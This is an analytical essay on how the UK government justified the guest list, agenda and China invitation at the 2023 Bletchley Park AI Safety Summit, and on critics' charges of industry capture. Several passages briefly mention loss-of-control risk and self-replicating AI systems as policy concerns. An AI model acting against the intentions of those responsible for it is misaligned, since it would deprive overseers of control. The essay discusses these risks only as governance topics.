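# The UK Government's Defence of the Guest List at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Summit

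## Why the government wanted a small summit on frontier AI (June to October 2023)

The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments, AI companies, researchers and campaigners, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was the first international summit on AI safety, and 28 countries attended, including China and the United States. The government limited attendance to about 100 places and the subject to the worst risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Unions, charities, rights groups and other civil society organisations complained about both choices, and many of them thought the companies had captured the event. The government set out most of its defence in public before the summit opened.

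### From a Downing Street meeting to a summit

On 24 May 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable models (then called frontier labs). The joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), covers risks from disinformation to "existential threats" but does not mention a summit. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), however, Sunak used the meeting to invite all three men to a summit, and each agreed to let officials test new models before release.

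If that account is right, the three labs were invited two weeks before the public heard of the summit and three months before the government published its objectives. The government later presented the company list as following from the summit's subject. For these three labs the invitation came first, although they would have qualified under almost any definition of the subject.

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* described the planned guests as "key countries, leading tech companies and researchers". It included supporting quotes from executives at DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Palantir and the British AI firm Faculty. Its only mention of civil society is in the quote from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

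Five days later, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) called for "global cooperation between nations and labs" and compared the summit to the COP climate conferences. He also wanted Britain to be the best country in the world for technology businesses, and presented AI safety as part of that plan. So the labs were already partners in a government programme some months before they attended the summit.

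The summit's planned subject narrowed over the summer. In June the government spoke of the risks of AI "including frontier systems", and in August of risks "especially at the frontier". By 4 September it was promising to focus on risks that the most powerful systems create or make much worse. By then the guest list also included civil society.

### The two organisers

On 10 August the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations* named two representatives to prepare the summit. Jonathan Black was the conventional choice. He had been deputy national security adviser and the Prime Minister's G7 and G20 "sherpa", the official who negotiates for a leader ahead of a summit. According to his biography at the Blavatnik School of Government, he was also one of the principal Brexit negotiators.

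Matt Clifford came from business, which the government described as rare for such a diplomatic role. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investment firm that recruits talented people, helps them find co-founders and backs the companies they start, many of them in AI. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, and the government said he would keep that post separate from the summit. He knew the field's leading figures well. In 2022 he brokered a meeting between Sunak, soon to become Prime Minister, and Sam Altman of OpenAI (Clarke, 2025, *Matt Clifford*). In spring 2023 he helped design the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a profile in TIME.

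These connections qualified Clifford for the job, but critics disliked them. The Citizens (2023), a campaign group, pointed out in a dossier that Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Entrepreneur First in 2017. Clifford still lists Hassabis among the firm's backers. Any list of frontier labs would have included DeepMind, so the tie does little to explain why it got a seat. The tie matters more for decisions that needed judgement, such as what to discuss and whom else to invite. ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* records the broader complaint that an unelected investor had too much say over AI policy.

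Sunak and Clifford, the two men on the political side of the summit, both later had dealings with Anthropic, one of its guests. In September 2025 ACOBA, the watchdog on former ministers' jobs, considered a paid post for Sunak as senior adviser to the company (*Business appointment application*, 2025). A year later Clifford joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. He at first planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, and The Stack reported that an MP called this a "clear conflict of interest". *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reports that he then gave up the chair. This has given people who distrusted the guest list more to cite, but it is not evidence of what either man intended in 2023.

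### What counted as frontier AI

The government explained its choice of subject in an introductory document, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so a model at the frontier one year can fall behind it the next. This definition is based on ability, not danger. That October, UKTN's *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* gave a different one, under which frontier models are those that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Because that wording includes danger in the definition, it settles much of the argument for focusing on frontier models in advance, whereas the government's wording still requires someone to show that the most capable models pose the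 worst dangers.

The government named two dangers. Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses a model to do serious harm, for instance in a biological or cyber attack. Loss of control risk is the risk that an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. (The document also allowed for a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities, so the boundary was a little softer than the word "frontier" suggests.)

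Clifford made the case for urgency days before the summit in a PoliticsHome article, *Britain can become a leader in AI safety*. He wrote that GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had taken 100 million times more computing power than a landmark image-recognition model of a decade earlier. The next generation was rumoured to involve 100 times more investment again, and nobody, not even the developers, knew what those models would be able to do. His argument rested on this uncertainty, as he accepted a week after the summit when he told MPs that the risk from existing models was "relatively low", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as his authority on large-scale misuse. Amodei may well have been right, but his view would not have reassured readers who already suspected that the labs had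 set the agenda.

The five objectives, which did not change between September and November, were to:

- reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need to act on them;
- set up a process for further international work;
- identify safety measures that individual organisations should take;
- find areas for joint research, including ways to evaluate what a model can do;
- show how safe development would let AI do good around the world.

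### The harms the government left to others

The summit did not focus mainly on misinformation, bias and discrimination, or the automation of jobs. The UK government denied that it was playing these risks down. It reasoned that the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process were already working on other risks, and that it had a domestic white paper on AI regulation. Jonathan Berry, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told UKTN that Britain did not want to add to "an already crowded space".

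The government's case depended heavily on its claim that others were already dealing with these harms, because it could not say that the harms fell outside "safety". Its own document defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic harms to individuals. When the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Clifford whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, he said he thought it was.

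Abroad, the claim was partly true. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that the existing forums either dealt mainly with other aspects of AI or consisted of advanced economies. That supports the case for a new meeting on frontier risk with a wider set of countries. But CSIS also counts nine countries at Bletchley Park that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership, among them Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and the Philippines. Leaving bias and job losses to those three bodies meant leaving these countries out of the discussion.

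The domestic half looked weaker under questioning. Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with Clifford, could not tell the committee whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election. The chair, Greg Clark, added that the government's voluntary scheme for public bodies to report on the algorithms they use had produced six reports in more than a year. Mian replied that regulators such as the Information Commissioner were already acting under existing law, and that the department would keep their powers under review.

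In practice the line was not strict. The first day's agenda included election disruption, the erosion of social trust and global inequality, as UKTN reported two weeks before the summit.

### A hundred places

In early October, Clifford explained on X that the summit would have about 100 attendees, split roughly equally among cabinet ministers, chief executives of frontier AI companies, academics, and representatives of international civil society. He attributed the limit to the size of the building and the wish for a tightly focused meeting, and said it forced "very tough decisions", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*. Many start-ups and investors had asked to come but would be left out, because places for companies were reserved for those building the most powerful models.

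Clifford knew this would raise fears that the largest companies would "pull up the drawbridge" by talking up the dangers of AI and welcoming rules that only they could afford to follow, keeping out competitors. He replied in the same thread, which Tech Monitor quotes at length, that he was aiming for the opposite. He wanted more scrutiny for companies whose systems might be dangerous, and freedom to innovate for companies with a narrower focus. He repeated the point almost word for word after the summit in *What does the future of AI look like?*

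He gave the MPs the fullest version of this argument. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and he expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much. He argued that small businesses would not train models at that price but would build products on models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and would need to know that the developer had made those models safe. He therefore thought the checks belonged with the developer, and said that "if you are building something unusually powerful you should face unusual scrutiny". He rejected the charge of regulatory capture, in which public rules or institutions come to serve the industry they are meant to oversee.

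This is a fairly strong reply to the drawbridge charge, because a duty that falls only on a few giants doesn't hinder a firm that will never train a frontier model. It is a weaker reply for a start-up that hopes to become a frontier lab, since the duties would apply as soon as it became one. Clifford himself told the committee that market concentration was one of the big questions the summit had left open.

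Being exempt from a rule also does not give a company a say in making it. Ekaterina Almasque of the venture capital firm OpenOcean told Tech Monitor that governments could not regulate AI in a way that fostered innovation unless start-ups were present. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, went further, arguing that a meeting built around the major developers assumes that governments and corporations know enough to understand the harms on behalf of everybody else.

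Ministers and organisers gave slightly different explanations for the summit's small size. The introductory document called a small discussion "necessary" to the objectives. Berry told UKTN that the building had "forced us into having a much smaller number of people" than ministers would have liked, which he called a "downside of Bletchley Park", but he added that the limit had brought "focus and discipline" to the guest list and the agenda. It may have done so, but if a hundred people was the right number for the work, there was no reason to wish for more, and if it was too few, the government had caused the problem by choosing the site. The UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* explains that choice, made in August, by the site's links to Alan Turing and the wartime codebreakers.

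### The defence as five premises

Nobody in government set the argument out in numbered steps. Pieced together from these statements, it runs as follows.

1. *The gravest new risks arise at the frontier.* This justifies the choice of subject. It settles nothing about the guests, since a person can accept it and still want a trade union or a disability charity to hear the discussion.
2. *Few companies work at the frontier.* Here is the reason for a short company list, and for turning away a start-up that builds on someone else's model. It has no bearing on the other three groups, which on Clifford's rough split had about three-quarters of the places.
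3. *Those companies need more scrutiny than others.* The labs had to be present, because ministers could hardly question them or win commitments from them otherwise. But a need for scrutiny gives no ground for keeping anyone else away. It is, if anything, an argument for more critics in the room.
4. *Other harms have other forums.* This premise comes closest to explaining absences. If bias and job losses belonged elsewhere, so did groups that worked only on them. It is as good as the forums in question, and they were uneven.
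5. *A small room can reach agreement.* That supports a cap of about 100 and is silent on who should fill it. The agreement that mattered most, the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, was also one between governments alone, so a few more campaigners would not have added a single party to the negotiation.

The government's test for companies was whether they built the most powerful models, which an outsider could check. Its criteria for academics and civil society were looser. It wanted participants "who have already done thinking in this area", and Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that choosing among countries, universities and civil society organisations had been a matter of judgement. Preferring people who had already thought about frontier risk is sensible enough for a two-day meeting, but it also favours those who already agreed that frontier risk should come first.

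## Inviting China and agreeing the Bletchley Declaration (September to November 2023)

### From "like-minded" countries to an invitation for Beijing

When the UK government announced the summit in June, it spoke of working with "likeminded allies", and Sunak described the event as one for like-minded countries. China did not obviously fit that description. Anu Bradford (2023), a law professor who studies technology regulation, wrote that the biggest choice facing British officials was whether to invite China or hold a smaller meeting of the G7 and other countries committed to liberal democracy.

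The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed on 19 September that Britain had invited China. The timing was awkward because the public had just learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. Cleverly argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech" (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*). When reporters asked whether China now counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman avoided the question, saying that China was an authoritarian country and a significant challenge, and that Britain should engage with it only when this served the British public.

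Later that week Cleverly and the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, defended the decision to the Financial Times. Dowden doubted that there could be "meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China", though he was still working out what part China would play. Cleverly said China would be active in AI whatever Britain did. ANSA (2023) reported that European Commission vice-president Vera Jourova, in Beijing that week, also urged engagement with China on AI governance and raised the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang.

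A week before the summit, Sunak (2023) gave the best-known version of the defence in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without "at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. Because he argued only for trying, a Chinese refusal would not have proved him wrong, and he admitted that day that he could not be certain China would come. His reasoning also matches the government's test for companies, which was the ability to build powerful AI. That test cannot explain why Kenya or Rwanda was invited, so the government must have used some other test for most countries.

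The AI minister, Lord Camrose, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that it would not be safe to have "a Chinese method" of ensuring safety and a different one for the rest of the world. On this view, China has to adopt common methods as well as attend the summit.

### The objections

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him asking him to reconsider the invitation. She argued that Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit (HuffPost UK, *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*). She also accused the government of inconsistency. Dowden himself had decided to strip the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G network, and she thought the same concerns should have determined the guest list (Forrest and Devlin, *Liz Truss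 ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, 2023).

The comparison with Huawei is weaker than it looks, because Huawei would have had equipment inside the network, whereas a summit delegate hears a discussion, and the risk depends on what people discuss. But the broader charge of inconsistency had some merit. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) accepts that the invitation could seem to contradict Britain's stance, given the government's many warnings about Chinese technology. It also points out that the 2023 foreign policy review, which called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", had left room for constructive relations. The invitation was therefore within written policy, even if it jarred with how ministers usually talked.

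Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, objected on security grounds. HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row* reported him saying in September that engaging with China "only makes us look weak". In PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*, he said he could understand the wish to bring everybody together to set rules. But he said China was a "malign actor" and already a leader in AI, and that Britain had become dependent on it. He wanted the government to work on Britain's own resilience instead.

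Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, disagreed with him, telling Forrest and Devlin that the invitation was "broadly good news". Seely saw a risk that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", but did not want to shut the country out before the conversation had started.

The mildest objection came from an EU official, who told reporters that Britain could invite whomever it wanted but expressed "maybe some reservation" about whether anyone could have "a very deep conversation" with a country that saw the technology so differently. The official was predicting how the talks would go, which makes this the easiest of the objections to check against what happened.

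### A thin layer and a thick one

Clifford's later account of the summit agrees with much of the EU official's point. He told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that Bletchley had tried to do two distinct things, one global and one among Western governments. The organisers had expected the global layer "to be thin" from the start, while he called the Western layer "quite thick and getting thicker".

He thought the thin layer was worth having because it got people talking. Before the summit, he and others from the team went to Beijing, where he found that they were "pushing on an open door". Staff at the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, gave a presentation on risks that included self-replicating AI systems and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He was struck by how closely these matched the risks listed on a Western AI safety forum. This is a point in favour of the summit's narrow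 subject, because British and Chinese officials could start from a shared list of frontier risks. Starting from surveillance or free expression would have been much harder.

Clifford also said that in late 2023 China "felt very behind", because American export controls on advanced chips seemed to be working. Huawei's chips then improved and Chinese confidence recovered. He doubted that Britain would have got even the declaration if the summit had taken place the following May, although he said this might be too pessimistic.

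Nobody can rerun the summit six months later to test this claim, but it is more than hindsight, because some people saw a brief opportunity at the time. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, records that several experts thought before the summit that the chance to include China might be "fleeting". Their reason was different. They thought that China's AI policy was still malleable and that China would be more inclined to reject principles the West had begun to draft without it. *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports a suggestion by the defence analyst Bill Drexel that Chinese leaders might cooperate more if they thought export controls had put American AI out of reach, because they would then have a motive to support strict international rules that slowed the United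 States down.

Other evidence points the opposite way. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists China as a participant in that summit, which took place in the month Clifford mentioned. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, describes concern about catastrophic risk as growing in China after Bletchley, with both the premier and the foreign minister calling for measures to prevent loss of human control. Leaders with growing concerns might well have signed something later. However, Clifford's claim was about what China would put in writing, and attending a summit is easier than signing a text. The claim also suits Clifford as one of the Bletchley summit's organisers, because it makes a modest document look well timed.

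### What the governments signed

The governments agreed the declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including China, the United States, India, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Nigeria. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that every nation represented there had signed, which may have been slightly inaccurate. LBC's *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?* listed New Zealand among the governments due to attend, but New Zealand was not one of the original 29 parties and joined only in October 2024.

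The declaration opens with the uses of AI in areas of daily life such as housing, employment and justice. The signatories called fairness, bias, privacy and similar issues "critically important" and welcomed the work on them in existing forums. They thereby backed, at least on paper, the government's division of work between the summit and other bodies.

The Declaration's central paragraph is about frontier AI. The signatories agreed that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control", in part because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems making disinformation worse. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This is strong language for a text that both China and the United States signed,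 and it is probably the most valuable result of the signatories' limited agreement.

The governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring the safety of their systems, including through testing and evaluations. The declaration does not name anyone to whom developers must answer, and it sets no consequence for failing to meet this responsibility. The signatories only "encourage" developers and others to provide "context-appropriate" transparency about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

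The governments also committed themselves to little. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own national policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. They recognised that national approaches "may differ" and said they would act on frontier risks "as appropriate". The declaration does not require signatories to pass a law, test a model, delay a release or hand over information. It has no deadlines, inspections or penalties, and does not mention military AI.

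The 29 parties that signed the declaration had conflicting interests, and they most likely agreed to it because it required so little of them. The number of people at the summit probably mattered much less, so the declaration is weak support for ministers' earlier argument that a small meeting could reach agreement.

The limited agreement at the summit did produce one practical task, an international scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. All the countries present backed the report, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), and Sunak said each had committed to nominate experts.

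China had its own reasons for coming. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that its delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had launched two weeks earlier, and asked for developing countries to have more say. Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, who led the delegation, told the opening session that all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Drexel took this as a reference to the American chip controls.

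### The second day

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* listed two parallel meetings on 2 November. Sunak was to host a small group of governments, companies and experts, while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, brought her international counterparts back together to agree next steps.

A week earlier Forrest and Devlin had reported that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to the second day. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) named the United States, the EU and several allies among those expected in Sunak's first session, but not China. On the first day of the summit Dowden told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would be working together in some sessions, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join". The phrase "like-minded countries" no longer fitted the whole summit, but Dowden used it to explain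 why China might be left out of part of it. In Chinese state media, Xing's *China takes safety initiative at AI summit in England* (2023) gave a different impression, describing Wu as leading a delegation to a two-day summit.

On 2 November Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. When a journalist asked Sunak why China had been left out, he did not answer directly. The next day Wu's ministry said he had been present on the second day. Reuters, in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), took this to mean that he had attended the meeting Sunak chaired. The ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British government, whose spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries.

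It is unclear whether Wu joined Sunak's meeting unannounced or spent the day with Donelan and other ministers. A photograph published with the ChinaTalk interview shows him in a bilateral meeting with Donelan at Bletchley Park that day, and her session would have been a natural one for a vice minister to attend. Reuters noted that he was junior to the other participants on the second day, which may explain his absence from the other photograph. Whichever session he attended, China was less excluded from the second day than the early reports suggested.

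China did not join the agreement to test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as participants, but not China. China's ministry would not tell Reuters why. It is unclear whether Britain wanted China to sign, since the plan was for governments to work with others that had "aligned interests".

### Were the critics wrong?

Sunak thought the declaration had settled the argument. He told the summit that some people had said he shouldn't invite China and others that he could never get an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong".

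Sunak was right about the second group, because China signed. But his best-known critics had made other objections. Truss had predicted that China would not keep its word, and its signature is very weak evidence against her because the declaration contains so few duties that China could hardly break it. Duncan Smith worried about Britain's security and how engagement made the country look, and a joint statement on AI risk does not address either concern. The government's decision to keep the second day's work on testing among allies was a better answer to him than Sunak's, though it also meant accepting part of his point.

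The EU official's doubt proved well founded. The conversation with China was broad but not very deep, much as Clifford had expected. Camrose's hope for a single method of ensuring safety was the least realised, since China was not among the governments that planned "shared methodologies on testing" on 2 November.

Singer nevertheless calls the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct". He notes that Chinese leaders now praise Bletchley repeatedly, and that the Communist Party's main policy plan of 2024 called for a body to oversee AI safety. The summit's influence on this is hard to judge, because Chinese researchers were already using the language of catastrophic risk when Clifford visited, and several Chinese academics, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had co-signed a call for tighter regulation the week before. Drexel warned Henshall not to read the summit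 as a sign that the two powers were "coming together on AI". Washington was tightening its chip controls at the time.

The invitation still looks defensible. Britain gave China a platform and a share of the credit. In return, China signed a declaration that included a sentence about catastrophic harm, and Britain gave it no part in model testing. Sunak's argument in October that a serious strategy had to include at least an attempt to engage China is enough to justify that exchange. His claim a week later that the critics had been proved wrong was too strong, because the declaration was non-binding.

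## The charge that industry dominated, and the government's replies (October 2023 onwards)

### The open letter

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the event "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The TUC brings together 48 British unions with 5.5 million members, Connected by Data campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, and Open Rights Group campaigns on privacy and free expression online.

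The signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, the European and international trade union confederations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Mozilla. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* also names the Open Data Institute, and Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* mentions members of the House of Lords.

The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI" and that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited". They called the summit a closed-door event, too focused on the remote dangers of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They pointed to harms that were already happening, such as algorithms firing people, lenders profiling applicants by postcode, and police relying on discredited software to predict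 crime. They also complained that a few large companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists.

They asked for affected communities to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and in the work that followed. With two days to go, that was close to impossible at the summit itself. They did not say how many seats would be enough or which decisions the communities should share in, so it is hard to know what would have satisfied them.

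The letter combines three complaints, and each needs different evidence. The first, that the summit addressed the wrong risks, concerns the agenda, and the government replied that other forums were dealing with bias and job losses. The second, that the wrong people were invited, can be checked against the guest list. The third, that companies were shaping rules meant to bind them, is a charge of regulatory capture, although the signatories did not use the term. To prove it, a critic has to show that the public got a worse rule, that the industry gained from it, and that the industry's influence caused it. The number of company guests alone can neither prove regulatory capture nor rule it out.

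### What the guest list shows

The UK government published its list of confirmed attendees the day after the letter. The list named 27 guest governments, 40 industry and related organisations, 46 academic and civil society bodies and 7 multilateral organisations. The total of 120 exceeded the "about 100 attendees" Clifford had announced, so the limit was somewhat flexible.

Industry was therefore not the largest group, and some of its sharpest critics had places. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, signed the letter and was also a guest. Other guests included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which is best known for exposing bias in facial recognition. Kate Bell of the TUC said that "unions and wider civil society" had been denied proper representation. She was right about unions, since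 the list included none. Other civil society groups did have places, so whether they were properly represented was a matter of degree.

The figure of 46 makes the guest list look more balanced than it was, though. It includes ARIA, the state research funder that Clifford himself chaired, and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company that was also on the industry list. Most of the others are universities, academies and think tanks. By a rough count, seven groups work mainly on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Alignment Research Center, and five work mainly on rights and present harms. Mian was right to tell the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the civil society guests were not confined to one kind of risk, but it was also fair to call the choice of guests "selective".

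Clifford's rule was that company places went to those building the most powerful models, but Sony and Salesforce fit it poorly. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and Graphcore had a better claim, since frontier models depend on their kind of hardware. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counted 34 technology companies among the 40 organisations, 16 of them start-ups or scale-ups, and found that half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. One of the established firms was Darktrace, a listed British cybersecurity company. According to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*, executives at other medium-sized listed companies were frustrated at being shut out because they lacked the largest models. They could reasonably have objected that Darktrace was included.

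The unions' case is stronger if the organisers made an exception to their rule for Salesforce, because they could then have used similar discretion to include the TUC.

However, a count of organisations does not show how much influence each one had. OpenAI and University College Cork each take up one line on the list, which does not record how many people each body sent, who spoke, who saw a draft of the declaration or who had met the Prime Minister beforehand. The list also does not show differences in bargaining power. The government wanted access to unreleased models, which only the companies could grant or refuse, while universities and charities had nothing comparable to withhold.

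### The first day and the second

On the first day the guests split into eight roundtables. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists four chairs who were ministers or officials, four from academic or civil society bodies, and none from a company. Marietje Schaake of Stanford's cyber policy centre chaired the roundtable on risks to society. Its summary called known frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", applying the language of catastrophic risk to the harms the open letter was about. Clifford told MPs that researchers from the new AI Safety Institute had opened one session by demonstrating bias in a model, which offered less ambitious career or life advice when given cues that the person asking was working class.

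Several of the first day's conclusions would have been uncomfortable for the labs, which counts against the charge that companies had captured it. Donelan's roundtable agreed that company safety policies do not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate. The group on loss of control raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development. The scientists wanted the burden of proving safety to stay with the vendors, and warned about the concentration of power. However, these conclusions were summaries of discussion, and the government published them with a note that they were not its policy.

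The second day had its own invitation list. Clifford told the committee that the organisers invited nine developers: the seven companies that had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, plus Mistral of France and Elon Musk's AI company. All nine agreed to the testing arrangement. Axios describes Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, as one of three civil society representatives "at the summit table". She praised the commitment to test models before release but warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

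The second day gives the critics better evidence than the full guest list does. Civil society and academia slightly outnumbered companies on the full list, but companies outnumbered civil society by three to one on the day that produced an agreement with them. This has an innocent explanation, since no testing agreement was possible without the developers. But this was also the session where someone might have asked for more than a voluntary promise, and with only three people from civil society present, it was far from certain that anyone would.

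The summit ended with Sunak interviewing Musk for almost an hour. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024), the Oxford political scientist Helen Margetts said she was uncomfortable watching a national leader question a tech mogul when it should have been the other way round. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, thought the summit had achieved its narrow aims but found the conversation "oddly deferential". He noted that Sunak let Musk's claims about work becoming optional go unchallenged and sought his approval for inviting China. Although the interview changed no rules, it made the government's talk of "unusual scrutiny" for powerful companies harder to believe.

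### What the government offered everyone else

The government answered the charge of exclusion by saying that the summit was only one part of a wider conversation. Donelan held a roundtable with civil society groups, four official partner events took place before the summit, and the public could put questions to the organisers in open sessions. Mian mentioned events and discussions with the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK, the technology industry's trade body. All three were also on the guest list, so those events mostly heard from organisations already invited to the summit.

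Donelan spoke at the AI Fringe, a programme of public events in London and other cities, on the day the open letter came out. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe* she called such events "absolutely crucial" for making sure "the voices of broader society are heard loud and clear". She said the summit would cover deepfakes and global inequality as well as public safety, and pointed out that the government's taskforce had recruited Rumman Chowdhury to lead its work on societal impacts. She also described Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions to open offices in Britain as a "ringing endorsement" of government policy, which may not have reassured listeners worried about the companies' influence.

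The letter's three coordinators were each due to speak the next day at the AI and Society Forum at the Wellcome Collection in London, where they could criticise the summit freely but could not affect it.

There is little sign that any of this gave outsiders a say over the outcome. The objectives did not change, and the guest list was almost final by the time Donelan spoke at the Fringe. The best evidence that they did have a say is that the declaration mentions fairness and bias and the first day included a roundtable on societal harms. Campaigners may have helped to get these topics included, but other governments had their own reasons to want them, and societal harms were on the agenda before the letter came out.

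Mian thought the press had "slightly overdone" the conflict. He told MPs that the supposed split between civil society worried about present risks and companies worried about existential ones was "massively oversold", since companies also work on bias and transparency. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about the wrong risks, but it doesn't address the complaint about who decides, because a company that studies bias in its own products is still judging its own products. Mian had made the same point a few minutes earlier, when he defended the AI Safety Institute by arguing that companies should not be "marking their own homework".

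### The organisers' ties to industry

Some of the suspicion was about Clifford personally. On the day of the open letter, Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) set out his links to AI investors as a reason to doubt the government's advisers. He had taken a sabbatical from his investment firm, Entrepreneur First, to prepare the summit, and went straight back afterwards. When an MP asked why he was not going to work for the AI Safety Institute, he replied, "I have patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders." A month after the summit he stepped down as the firm's chief executive to focus on AI there full-time (UKTN, *Matt Clifford steps down as Entrepreneur First CEO to focus on AI*, 2023). Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, based on a later freedom of information request, reported that the firm held stakes in 449 technology companies.

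There is a decent case for having appointed Clifford anyway. He had invested in new technology for 12 years, and his portfolio was mainly start-ups, whose interests often differ from those of OpenAI or Google. But he recommended close scrutiny for the giants and freedom for everyone else, which may well be the right policy but is also one that a start-up investor gains from.

Two of Clifford's investments were in companies on the guest list. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists Helsing, a German defence AI company, and Faculty, a British AI firm in which he had sold his stake by the time the register was published. Neither was an obvious builder of frontier models. But the register dates from February 2025, and it does not show what he owned in 2023 or that he got either company invited. Faculty had also supplied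 a supporting quote for the summit in June 2023, before he was appointed.

According to the register, when Clifford became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in January 2025, the department barred him from making new AI investments and required him to try to sell his Faculty shares, at no more than their price when he signed. The register lists no such conditions for the summit. The department could already set such conditions in 2023. A UK government register shows that Ian Hogarth, who chaired the AI taskforce, had agreed limits on his investments from his first day that June. Publishing similar terms for Clifford would have taken little effort and answered some of the suspicion before the summit began.

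Sunak's ties came later. After leaving office he took paid, part-time posts as a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, both of them guests at Bletchley Park. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Anthropic post set these conditions:

- he must never use privileged information from his time in office;
- until July 2026, two years after he left office, he must not lobby the UK government for the company or initiate any contact with it on the company's behalf;
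- for the same two years he must not advise on bids or contracts involving the government;
- for those two years his advice must keep to strategy, the economy and geopolitics, and avoid conflicts with his time as Prime Minister.

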